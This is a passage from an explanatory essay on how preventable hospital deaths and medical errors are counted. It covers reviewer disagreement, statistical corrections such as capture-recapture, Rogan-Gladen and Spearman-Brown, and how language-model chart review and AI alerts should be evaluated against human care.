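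The same problem affects comparisons over time. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. That is about six times the Harvard study's rate, but care did not necessarily become six times as dangerous. The newer study combined triggers with record review and, as NEJM Journal Watch explains, counted injuries that needed only additional monitoring or treatment. Fierce Healthcare attributes the Harvard study's low rate to its narrower criteria. The definition alone can make a large difference. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (HHS OIG, 2022) found that 25% of Medicare patients were harmed in hospital, or 12% if temporary harm is excluded.

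A wider search mostly adds milder injuries, so a smaller share of the events it finds are fatal. In the 2008 review, a median of 7.4% of adverse events were fatal. In the Massachusetts study, seven of 978 were, or 0.7%. Applying the older percentage to the newer count would give 72 deaths, about ten times the actual number. Reviewers judged 222 of the 978 events preventable, but only one of the seven deaths. One death is too few to support a rate of preventable deaths, since by chance there could easily have been none or three.

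Gaps in the records push the baseline down. If reviewers never mistake illness for harm, then:

harm found = actual harm × share that staff record × share of recorded harm that reviewers find

Suppose care at a hospital injures 100 patients, staff record 70 of the injuries, and a study's reviewers find 85% of those. The study will report about 60 injuries. If another hospital also injures 100 patients but its staff record only 40 of the injuries, the study will report 34, and that hospital will look much safer.

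### Estimating the harm that nobody found

Researchers can sometimes compare two searches to estimate how much harm they missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count animals by marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose method A finds 60 adverse events and method B finds 40, and 20 of these are the same events. Together they have found 80. Method B caught 20 of A's 60 events, or one third. If B catches a third of all events, then its 40 must be a third of the total, so the total is 120:

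estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

About 40 events therefore escaped both methods. This calculation works only if the methods are independent, meaning that B is just as likely to find an event that A found as one that A missed. In hospitals, they often aren't independent. A dramatic event, such as surgery on the wrong leg, will probably appear in both the record and a staff report. If such events raised the overlap to 30, the estimated total would fall to 80, however many less obvious injuries both methods had missed. The estimate is too high when the methods tend to find different kinds of events. If nurses mostly report falls and patients mostly complain about surgery, the overlap might be only 10, and the estimated total would be 240. Failing to recognize that two descriptions refer to the same event also reduces the overlap and inflates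 the estimate.

The Dutch study allows a rough test of capture-recapture, because the researchers matched reports only to the 498 events they already knew about. Staff reported ten of these events and patients reported nine, with one in common, so the method gives a total of 90 instead of 498. The error may be due to chance, because the overlap is so small. If staff and patients had reported independently, the chance of at least one shared event would have been about one in six. With two shared events, the estimate would have been 45.

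### Using language models to read the records

Record review takes a lot of doctors' time, so researchers have begun to use language models to read the records. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* (Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues, 2025) used them to look for blood clots in the lungs that patients developed in hospital. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) used six models to look for missed diagnoses in 288 emergency department records from one US hospital network. Two emergency physicians also judged each record, and the two agreed 82% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pairs of physicians averaged 0.78. The models' average agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.31 to 0.75 on the same scale.

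Those averages hide how differently the models behaved. For 97 of the patients, who had moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within a day, the published percentages convert to these counts:

| Reviewer | Records judged to have a missed diagnosis | Share of the 97 | Missed diagnoses in common with the physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 18 | 19% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 39% | 10 |
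| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 14% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 11% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 9% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 3% | 1 |

The human error rate for the same 97 patients would range from 3% to 39%, depending on which model reviewed the records. GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians most often over all 288 records, but among these 97 patients it found only one of the 18 missed diagnoses that the physicians identified. When errors are uncommon, a reviewer that rarely finds any can still agree with the others most of the time. A model that never found an error would have agreed with the physicians on 79 of the 97 records.

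The researchers last ran these models in March 2026, and newer ones may do better. Marks and colleagues recommend using models to choose which records physicians should read. In their data, this would have cut reading time from 24 hours to about 12 while keeping at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. That would help a hospital that wants cases to learn from, but a baseline built this way could be a fifth too low.

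False alarms can distort the count even more. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025), a review, describes a test in which a model searched cancer patients' records for drug harm. The model flagged about 95% of the records that involved harm and correctly cleared about 94% of those that didn't, but only about 15% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that roughly 1% of the records involved harm. In 10,000 records, about 110 would be real cases. The model would find about 105 of them and raise nearly 600 false alarms, so counting every alarm as harm would give more than six times the true number of cases.

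Researchers can subtract the expected false alarms, but when harm is this rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the model actually cleared 93% of the harmless records rather than 94%, false alarms alone could explain the whole count.

Using an AI to measure the human error rate can also bias the comparison in the AI's favor. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 1,000 patients. The doctor gets 50 wrong and the AI gets 70 wrong, including 20 patients for whom they make the same mistake. If the AI then marks both sets of answers, it will approve all of its own. It will mark the doctor wrong in the 30 cases where only the doctor erred and the 50 where only the AI did. The doctor's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, while the AI's falls from 7% to zero. Using a different model to mark the answers helps only to the extent that it makes different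 mistakes. It is safer for physicians to read a random sample of the records, including ones in which the model found nothing wrong, and for researchers to use the results to correct the model's count.

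## Judging whether better care would have prevented a death

Finding an error in a dead patient's record doesn't show that the patient would have lived without it. No test can confirm what would have happened with different care, so researchers ask doctors to read the record and give an opinion. The lowest estimates of deaths from medical error are based on thousands of these opinions, so it matters exactly what the doctors had to decide.

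### Four questions in one headline

*Preventable deaths due to problems in care in English acute hospitals* (Hogan, Healey and colleagues, 2012) describes a woman in her 40s who came to hospital with vomiting, weight loss and night sweats. Doctors took 21 days to confirm that she had ovarian cancer. On day 19 they treated her breathlessness as a chest infection, and two days later she collapsed and died of a blood clot in the lungs. Nobody had assessed her risk of clots or given her drugs to prevent them.

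A newspaper would probably call this a death from medical error, but that phrase merges four questions:

1. Was there an error? Yes, because staff took no steps to prevent a clot.
2. Did the error harm her? Probably, although preventive drugs don't stop every clot.
3. Did the harm cause her death? Here it did. Another patient might suffer an injury in hospital and then die of something else.
4. How long would she otherwise have lived? That depends on how far the cancer had spread and how well treatment would have worked.

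The number of deaths counted falls as the criteria get stricter. Hogan's reviewers read the records of 1,000 adults who died in 2009 at ten English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run one or more hospitals. They found that a problem in care had contributed to 131 of the deaths. They judged 52 of those deaths preventable, including the woman's. They estimated that about 21 of the 52 patients had a year or more to live when they were admitted. The headline figure could therefore be 13%, 5% or 2%, depending on which deaths are counted.

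Some of the 131 problems were not mistakes. A clot-dissolving drug can cause a fatal bleed in the brain even when a doctor is right to give it after a heart attack. Other patients suffered from poor care but were so ill that the reviewers thought they would have died during that hospital stay anyway. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2017) objects to the 251,454 figure on similar grounds, because an adverse event that precedes a death may not have caused it.

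The count falls even faster if researchers start with all admissions. In the Massachusetts study of 2,809 admissions, 191 patients had a preventable adverse event, according to The Hospitalist. The event was serious, life-threatening or fatal for 29 of them, and one patient died a preventable death.

Researchers can also estimate how many deaths errors cause by comparing patients, without asking for anyone's opinion. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a US study, compared patients who had a potential diagnostic error with others at the same hospitals. Within 30 days, 15.6% of patients with a potential error had died, compared with 14.8% of the others, a gap of 0.7 percentage points before rounding. Of every 1,000 patients with a potential error, 156 died, about seven more than if they had died at the same rate as the others. Counting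 all 156 as deaths from error would overstate the number about twentyfold. The true effect may be larger than seven, because some potential errors were probably unrelated earlier visits to an emergency department. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

### The six-point scale

Most reviews of hospital deaths use a six-point scale and count a death as preventable if better care would, more likely than not, have averted it. The largest English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), added 24 trusts to the ten in an earlier study. Experienced doctors reviewed 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of the 34 trusts.

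| Grade | Judgment | Deaths out of 3,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not avoidable, or no problem in care contributed | 3,061 |
| 2 | Slight evidence that it was avoidable | 115 |
| 3 | Possibly avoidable, but less than 50–50 | 101 |
| 4 | Probably avoidable, more than 50–50 | 74 |
| 5 | Strong evidence that it was avoidable | 45 |
| 6 | Definitely avoidable | 4 |

Grades 4 to 6 add up to 123 deaths, or 3.6%. Reviewers were certain about only four of them. Starting the count at grade 5 would lower the result to 1.4%, and starting at grade 3 would raise it to 6.6%. In the original ten trusts, the same two changes would move the result from 5.2% to 2.3% or 8.5%. Across England, 2.3% would mean about 5,200 preventable deaths a year, and 8.5% about 19,400.

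A 50% cut-off can mislead even if every reviewer's judgment is sound. If ten patients who died each had a 40% chance of surviving with better care, better care would have saved about four, but the cut-off counts none of the deaths as preventable. If each had a 60% chance, better care would have saved about six, but the cut-off counts all ten.

In the English data, these two errors may roughly cancel out. If grades 2 to 6 mean that better care had a 10%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% chance of saving the patient, it would have saved about 136 of the 3,400 patients, which is close to the official count of 123. But grade 1 contains so many deaths that a 1% chance for each of those patients would add another 31.

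Labels also vary in meaning between fields, so comparing two studies requires checking their cut-offs. *Preventable trauma deaths in the Western Cape of South Africa* uses "potentially preventable" for deaths in which the patient had a 25% to 50% chance of survival. Hogan's rule would exclude most of those deaths.

Even Hogan's own figure fell between rounds, from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues list other possible reasons. The later patients seemed sicker, as 11.4% had metastatic cancer, up from 6.0%. Orders not to resuscitate had become easier to see in the records. Doctors may also have grown more reluctant to criticize colleagues.

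The researchers had also reworded the question. In 2009, the question was whether problems in care had caused or contributed to the death. Later, it was whether there was evidence that the patient would have survived without those problems, which is harder to show. The share of deaths with at least slight evidence of avoidability fell by a similar amount, from 11.3% to 9.4%, though that change could be due to chance. The share in grades 2 and 3 combined stayed at about 6%, so the drop was almost entirely in grades 4 to 6.

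### From 23% to 0.5% in veterans' hospitals

In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published the study that did most to start the argument over how much longer patients who died would have lived with better care. Fourteen internists wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001).

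Hayward and Hofer then estimated that 0.5% of the patients, or roughly one per 10,000 admissions, would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal (*Errors in the report on medical errors?*, 2001).

Applying these shares to all US hospital deaths shows how much the question matters. There were about 715,000 such deaths in 2010, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited by Skeptical Scalpel (2016), a surgeon's blog.

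| What counts as a preventable death | Share of deaths | Equivalent among 715,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable | 22.7% | 162,000 |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% | 43,000 |
| Patient would have lived three months in good cognitive health | 0.5% | 3,600 |

The same reviews can produce an estimate of 162,000 deaths or one of 3,600. Neither is a serious national estimate, because 111 veterans don't represent all US patients.

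The drop from 6% to 0.5% partly reflects how long patients had left to live, and partly a statistical correction Hayward and Hofer made for disagreement between reviewers. The 0.5% is an average over uncertain ratings rather than a count of identifiable patients, since 0.5% of 111 patients is about half a person.

Lucian Leape, who had worked on both the Harvard study and the Institute of Medicine report, attacked the paper in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He argued that 6% was remarkably close to the Harvard study's 8%, so newspapers should have reported that the new study confirmed the old one. He also suspected that many of the new study's reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that the problem was smaller than people said. He thought the Harvard reviewers had no such motive because nobody yet knew how large the numbers would be.

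The match between 6% and 8% is weak evidence. Leape pointed out that 6% of 111 is only seven patients. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 3% to 12%. The older figure is also hard to interpret. Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, found that the studies behind the Institute's estimate had not defined "preventable" or formally tested whether reviewers agreed about it.

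Leape's suspicion about motives is plausible but hard to test. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that the project began long before the Institute's report came out in 1999. That weakens the suspicion, but the Harvard results had been in print since 1991, so the reviewers could still have known about the controversy. They also knew that every patient had died, and knowing this tends to push reviewers the other way, toward blaming the care.

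### Do the last few weeks of life count?

Leape's strongest objection was that it is ethically indefensible to suggest that an error matters less because the patient was going to die soon. Hospitals study errors to protect the next patient, and the same mistake could kill someone with decades to live. Kevin Kavanagh of Health Watch USA, a patient advocacy group, similarly argues in Medical Xpress' *Preventing hospital-related deaths due to medical errors* (2017) that an error is no less severe if it shortens life by only a few days.

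Hayward agreed that a short prognosis doesn't make errors unimportant. But he said many of the "errors" in his study were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients, and few were outright blunders. He also warned that safety systems aimed only at prolonging life could worsen care for dying patients, some of whom would rather have less pain or less treatment.

Leape is right that how long a patient had left to live should not decide whether a hospital investigates a mistake, but it should count in an estimate of what an AI system would achieve. If a system prevents 1,000 deaths and most of those patients die of cancer within weeks, it has done some good, but much less than "1,000 lives saved" suggests.

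A three-month cut-off is a crude way to allow for how long patients would otherwise have lived. It gives no weight to a patient who would have lived ten more weeks, and it treats four months the same as 40 years. Adding up the years lost avoids both problems. Among the 131 patients in Hogan's first study whose care contributed to their deaths, the median remaining life was six months, but the mean was 2.1 years because a few patients with a decade or more ahead of them account for much of the total.

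Researchers need to apply the same adjustment to the AI as to humans. If they left frail patients out of the human death toll but counted every frail patient the AI harmed, the AI would look worse than it is.

### Where 22,165 and 7,150 come from

Rodwin and colleagues (2020), in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, the Yale meta-analysis, combined eight studies in which doctors had reviewed random or consecutive hospital deaths. Of 12,503 deaths, the pooled estimate of the preventable share was 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 4.1%. The lower of its two national totals counts only patients who would otherwise have lived more than three months. Both totals come from simple multiplication:

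3.1% × 715,000 = 22,165

1.0% × 715,000 = 7,150

Based on the confidence interval alone, the first total could be from about 15,700 to 29,300. The second is much less certain because only two studies had reported results for patients with more than three months to live. Hayward and Hofer's study found 0.5%, and the other, from a single hospital in Ottawa, found 1.0%.

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four doctors rate the preventability of each of the 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital over three months, from 0 (not preventable at all) to 100. Four-fifths of the scores were zero, and 2.6% were above 50. A statistical model placed 31 deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. For five of these, at least half of the doctors thought the patient would probably have lived another three months with error-free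 care.

The estimate of 7,150 deaths a year in the United States is therefore based on five people in Ottawa. If chance were the only source of error, the true number could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 17,000. Using Hayward and Hofer's 0.5% would halve the estimate. Most preventable deaths probably happen to people who are already near death, but 7,150 is too uncertain to use as a baseline.

### Do the figures apply to the United States?

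All eight pooled studies came from Europe or Canada. Kavanagh, responding to an earlier estimate from British data, argued that results from national health systems can't measure the quality of a fragmented American one. Benjamin Rodwin, the meta-analysis's lead author, accepts part of this criticism and said that more direct US studies are needed (Medical Xpress, 2020). He also suggested that the alarming estimates of two decades earlier may have led hospitals to improve, which would make recent rates lower.

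Where people die also affects the preventable share of hospital deaths. The lowest share in the meta-analysis came from a study in Norway, where many patients enter hospital for end-of-life care. Suppose two countries each have 30 preventable hospital deaths, but one has 1,000 hospital deaths and the other has 1,500 because it has few hospices. The preventable share is 3% in the first and 2% in the second. Using the second country's 2% to estimate preventable deaths in the first would give 20 instead of 30.

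The US evidence is thin and mostly covers particular groups of patients. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* examined 1,163 deaths in one state after procedures to open blocked heart arteries, and local reviewers judged 10% preventable. *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality* (Rhee, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It identified 300 patients with sepsis at six US hospitals who died or left for hospice care. Reviewers judged 3.7% of these deaths definitely or moderately likely to have been preventable, and another 8.3% possibly preventable.

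The share of hospital deaths that are preventable could well be higher in the US than the pooled 3.1%. But Kavanagh and his co-authors estimate about 200,000 preventable deaths a year, which would be 28% of all US hospital deaths, and the estimate of 251,454 would be 35%. The highest share in the earlier research that Kobewka and colleagues summarize is 27%. Kavanagh argues that poor records hide many preventable deaths, and they surely hide some. But if the true share were 28%, reviewers who found 3.1% would have missed about eight of every nine preventable deaths.

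Kavanagh also notes that even 25,000 deaths a year would be about five per US hospital, which he considers intolerable. That is a good argument for making hospitals safer, and it doesn't depend on the larger number.

### Perfect care and a particular AI

Sepsis is a common target for AI alerts, which warn staff that a patient may be developing it. The study by Rhee and colleagues shows that such an alert might prevent few sepsis deaths. Reviewers found shortcomings in the care of 68 of the 300 patients who died, and they judged 36 of the deaths at least possibly preventable. But they were told to assume that every recommended treatment was available, even where it wasn't. If a patient died waiting because no surgeon was free, the death counted as preventable, although an alert can't make a surgeon available.

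The reviewers identified 42 major errors in the 36 deaths:

| What went wrong | Errors | Would an alert for unnoticed sepsis help? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognized the infection or sepsis too late | 9 | Possibly |
| Staff recognized it but gave antibiotics late | 7 | Only as a reminder |
| Staff gave the wrong antibiotic | 10 | No |
| Staff were late to drain, remove or operate on the source of infection | 7 | Only as a reminder |
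| Other problems, such as surgical bleeding or drug side effects | 9 | No |

An alert that only detects sepsis could therefore address at most nine of the 300 deaths, or 3%. It would also have to sound early enough, staff would have to act on it, and the patient would have to respond to treatment. Suppose it sounds in time for two-thirds of the nine patients, staff act on half of those alerts, and a third of those patients survive as a result:

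9 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1

With these invented numbers, the alert saves one patient for every 300 sepsis deaths. A company that cited all 68 cases of poor care as the problem its product solves would overstate the benefit by a factor of 68.

Preventable deaths also tend to involve several failures. Hogan's reviewers found 128 problems in the 52 preventable deaths in their first study, and nearly three-quarters of those patients had more than one problem. Fixing a single problem might not have saved them. In five of the 52 deaths, all the problems occurred before the final admission, so a tool that works only on hospital wards could not have helped.

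On the other hand, an AI might prevent some deaths that reviewers classify as unpreventable. Rhee's reviewers judged doctors by what they could reasonably have known at the time. If a rare microbe killed a patient and doctors identified it only after an extensive search, the death did not count as preventable. An AI that recognized the infection on the first day might have saved that patient. Nearly three-quarters of the 300 patients already had sepsis when they arrived at the hospital, and the study didn't examine whether earlier help at home or in a nursing home could have saved them. The preventable share is the most that ordinary good hospital care could achieve, so a system that does better or reaches patients sooner could prevent more deaths.

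Testing whether an alert saves lives is harder than comparing death rates before and after. Rhee and colleagues warn that programs to improve sepsis care also lead staff to recognize milder cases. Suppose a hospital identifies 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 30 die. It then installs an alert that also picks up 50 milder cases, of whom two die, as they would have without it. The death rate among patients with recognized sepsis falls from 30% to 21%, but the alert hasn't saved anyone.

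## Correcting for reviewers who disagree

Doctors who judge preventability often disagree about the same death. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, five outside specialists read descriptions of 36 severely injured patients who had died at an Amsterdam hospital. They classified each death as preventable, potentially preventable or not preventable. Their agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

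When preventable deaths are rare, reviewers' mistakes usually raise the count rather than cancel out over many deaths, even though some reviewers are too harsh and others too lenient.

### Why mistakes inflate a rare count

Suppose ten of 1,000 hospital deaths were preventable, and reviewers recognize 80% of preventable deaths (their sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of the others (their specificity). They find eight of the ten preventable deaths, but they also wrongly blame the care for 5% of the other 990, or about 50 deaths. The study therefore reports about 58 preventable deaths instead of ten.

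If p is the true share of deaths that were preventable, then:

apparent share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

= 0.80 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.75%

These reviewers are fairly accurate, but their count is nearly six times too high because there are 99 unpreventable deaths for every preventable one. The same reviewers would do better if preventable deaths were more common:

| True share | Apparent share |
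|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

When the true rate is above 20%, these reviewers miss more preventable deaths than they wrongly count as preventable, so their total is too low. The rate at which the two errors cancel out depends on the reviewers' accuracy, but Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) also use 20% as a rough guide. They warn that when the true rate is below 20%, ratings with low or moderate reliability will generally produce a large overestimate.

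The same reviewer mistakes can hide the benefit of an AI system, because they inflate the estimated share of preventable deaths both with and without it. Suppose a tool halves the true share from 2% to 1%. The reviewers' figure falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%, a drop of about 12%.

### Working back to the true share

Anyone who knows the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover p:

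p = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV tests in an East African survey. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's known error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arises because an earlier study measured the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected people.

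As with the search of cancer records, a small mistake about specificity can ruin the correction. In the invented example, an analyst who thought the reviewers' specificity was 97% instead of 95% would estimate the true share at 3.6%. One who thought it was 94% would get a share below zero. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result shows that the assumed accuracy doesn't fit the data. The 3.6% is also wrong, but the analyst couldn't tell that from the number alone.

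The correction has the same strengths and weaknesses when an AI model does the judging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when one model marks another's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, meaning the judge is barely better than chance. GPT-5 mini was close to chance in the emergency department research, where it found one of 18 missed diagnoses and wrongly flagged two of the other 79 records. Its sensitivity was about 6% and its specificity about 97%, so the correction would divide by 0.03. An error of one percentage point in the apparent share would change the corrected share by about 33 points.

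Comparing people with an AI system is harder still, because reviewers may not judge both equally well. Suppose 2% of deaths are preventable under either, and reviewers have a specificity of 95% for the doctors' cases but 98% for the AI's, perhaps because its notes are tidier. The apparent shares are then 6.5% for the doctors and 3.6% for the AI, so the AI appears to cut preventable deaths by almost half even though the true shares are equal. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group with its own sensitivity and specificity unless there is good reason to think they are the same.

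### Measuring agreement when nobody knows the answer

Researchers can't measure reviewers' specificity directly, because no laboratory can check their verdicts as it can check an HIV test. But researchers can have several doctors review each death and estimate the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between cases.

*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) did this with 191 UK deaths and 111 US deaths. The UK patients were over 65 and had entered hospital with breathing problems. Twenty-two senior doctors wrote 653 reviews of their records. The US deaths came from Hayward and Hofer's study of veterans' hospitals, so they don't independently confirm that study's result. In both countries, reviewers rated each death on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable,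 and also on a scale from 0 to 100.

On the five-point scale, a single review had a reliability of 0.27 in the UK and 0.23 in the US. The UK figure means that differences between the deaths accounted for only 27% of the variation in ratings. Another 14% came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others. The remaining 58% was a mixture of inconsistency and individual reactions to particular cases, as when a usually lenient doctor objects strongly to one decision.

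The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how an average reviewer would have rated each death without this noise. Before the correction, reviewers judged the death "probably" or "definitely" preventable in 9.3% of UK ratings and 8.6% of US ratings. After it, the model estimated that under 1% of deaths would be rated that way.

The correction makes such a difference because noise spreads ratings out. On the 0–100 scale, the middle half of the UK ratings ran from 3 to 28. Removing the noise narrowed that range to 7 to 18 but barely moved the median, from 10 to 11. Most of the ratings above 50 therefore came from reviewers who judged a death more harshly than other reviewers would have.

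As an extreme example, suppose the average reviewer would score each of 1,000 deaths at 20, but one reviewer in ten would score any given death above 50. A study with one review per death would report about 100 preventable deaths, although the average reviewer would not call any of them preventable. A second study of the same deaths with different reviewers would also report about 100, but mostly different ones.

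### How many reviews are enough?

Averaging several reviews of the same death reduces the noise. If one review has a reliability of 0.25, real differences make up one quarter of the variation and noise makes up three quarters. Averaging 12 independent reviews leaves the real differences at 0.25 but cuts the noise to a twelfth of 0.75, or 0.0625. Real differences then make up 0.25 out of 0.3125, or 80% of the variation.

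The general version is the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviews:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

= 12 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3 ÷ 3.75 = 0.8

Two reviews would give a reliability of only 0.4, three would give 0.5, and 27 would give 0.9. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) examined 23 earlier studies and found single-review reliabilities of 0.10 to 0.50 for preventable deaths. They estimate that if a single review has a reliability of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a death before imposing sanctions or changing its procedures in response.

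Most estimates of preventable deaths in US hospitals have used one to three reviewers per death, according to Hayward and colleagues. In their simulations, taking the majority view of three reviewers could overstate the share of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with using 50 reviewers. If the 3.1% in the Yale meta-analysis were overstated by that much, the corrected US total would be about 11,000 to 15,000 deaths a year instead of 22,165. Nobody has shown that it is, and the studies behind it used different methods.

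A researcher who wants only an overall rate doesn't need 12 reviews of every death, because noise can also average out across deaths if the sample is large enough. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticized a British government plan to rank about 160 hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Each hospital would have about 13 deaths reviewed, and if 5% of deaths are preventable, fewer than one of those would be preventable on average. Even if half of deaths were preventable at every hospital, chance alone would make the worst hospital look 5.5 times as bad as the best. A study that compared a few hospitals with and without an AI system on 13 deaths each would have the same problem.

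### A correction that raised the count

The Ottawa study shows that correcting for disagreement doesn't always lower the result. Kobewka and colleagues found that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.14, even though the four doctors rating each death all read the same summary. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 25 reviews per death, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

The researchers used latent class analysis, a method that sorts cases into hidden groups by looking for patterns in the ratings. They set the number of groups to two and estimated that 8.4% of deaths belonged to the group with higher ratings, which they labeled "possibly preventable". The 31 deaths mentioned earlier, or 6.5%, are those that were more likely than not to belong to this group, according to the model.

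A death in this group had only a 25.0% chance of getting a rating above 50 from any one reviewer. A death in the other group had a 99.4% chance of getting 50 or less. Treating these figures as sensitivity and specificity gives:

apparent share = 0.25 × 8.4% + 0.006 × 91.6% = about 2.6%

This matches the share of ratings above 50. Noise lowered the apparent share here, because reviewers missed three quarters of the "possibly preventable" group and raised few false alarms. But Kobewka and colleagues had warned that poor agreement inflates estimates of preventable deaths.

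The explanation is that "possibly preventable" does not mean "preventable". Half of the ratings in this group were between 0 and 25. If each rating is taken as the midpoint of its range, the group's average was at most about 35 out of 100, well short of "more likely than not". Manaseki-Holland's model estimated how many deaths an average reviewer would score above 50, and found almost none. The Ottawa model estimated how many deaths belonged to a group that reviewers tended to score higher than the rest. Kobewka and colleagues say that better care would have prevented only some of the deaths in that group, and that they can't tell how many.

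The model's estimates of the reviewers' accuracy were also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 0% to 32% for sensitivity and 55% to 99.7% for specificity.

### Averaging the ratings instead

Abel and Lyratzopoulos suggest estimating the number of preventable deaths without a cut-off, by multiplying the average chance that a death was preventable by the number of deaths.

Applied to the ratings above, the three methods give very different results:

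| Method | UK | US veterans | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of individual ratings on the "preventable" side | 9.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Average rating from 0 to 100, read as a percentage | 17.5% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Share of deaths after modeling the disagreement | Under 1% | Under 1% | 8.4%, "possibly preventable" |

Applied to 715,000 US hospital deaths, the figures in the Ottawa column would give about 19,000, 41,000 or 60,000 deaths, all from the same doctors reading the same summaries. The patients also differed between the studies, so comparisons within a column are more informative than comparisons between columns.

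Averaging avoids the problem of harsh ratings crossing a cut-off, but it has an upward bias. A reviewer can't score a hopeless case below zero, so any mistake about it raises the average. Even so, the UK average of 17.5%, the highest in the table, would mean about 125,000 US deaths a year, about half of the BMJ's 251,000.

### Ratings that can only rank

These calculations all assume that a rating of 60 means roughly a 60% chance of survival with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no evidence for this. Doctors are poor at predicting survival even for living patients, and it is harder to judge how a dead patient would have fared with different care. The ratings may only rank cases, so that a death scored 60 was probably more preventable than one scored 30, but not necessarily twice as preventable. In that case, neither a cut-off nor an average gives the number of preventable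 deaths. The researchers argue strongly against using the ratings for a "casualty count", an objection that also applies to their own figure of under 1%.

Greater agreement among reviewers would not remove a bias they all share. If every reviewer estimated the chance that a death was preventable at double its true value, they would agree perfectly, but their average would also be double the true value. Knowing that the patient died can push all the reviewers in the same direction, and no measure of reliability can detect that.

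Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggested in 2019 that researchers should perhaps stop estimating the absolute share of deaths that are preventable and have reviewers rate the quality of care. Kobewka and colleagues would rather count events that are easier to establish, such as hospital infections and drug errors. Either approach could show whether care was better with an AI system than without it, but would not supply the number of preventable deaths needed to calculate net lives saved.

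### A procedure for studies that still need a count

Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, offer a 44-item checklist for reporting this kind of research. They cite a review of trigger-tool studies in which 23% didn't specify how many people had done the first reading of each record. Their reporting items and the statistical work above suggest the following steps:

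1. Have several doctors review each death independently and record their ratings before they talk to one another, since one confident colleague can sway a group. If that is too expensive, do it for a random sample of the deaths.
2. Assign records to reviewers at random, and don't rely only on doctors from the hospital where the patients died. In a comparison with AI, each reviewer should get cases from both sides, so that a harsh reviewer doesn't count against only one of them.
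3. Report the reliability of a single review for the preventability judgment itself, and explain how it was calculated. Agreement that an injury occurred is a different measurement.
4. Publish the number of ratings at every point on the scale, and justify any cut-off. Other researchers can then try a different one.
5. Give the uncorrected and corrected results together, state what the model counts as preventable, and show how far the answer moves under other reasonable assumptions.

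## Correcting for knowledge of the outcome

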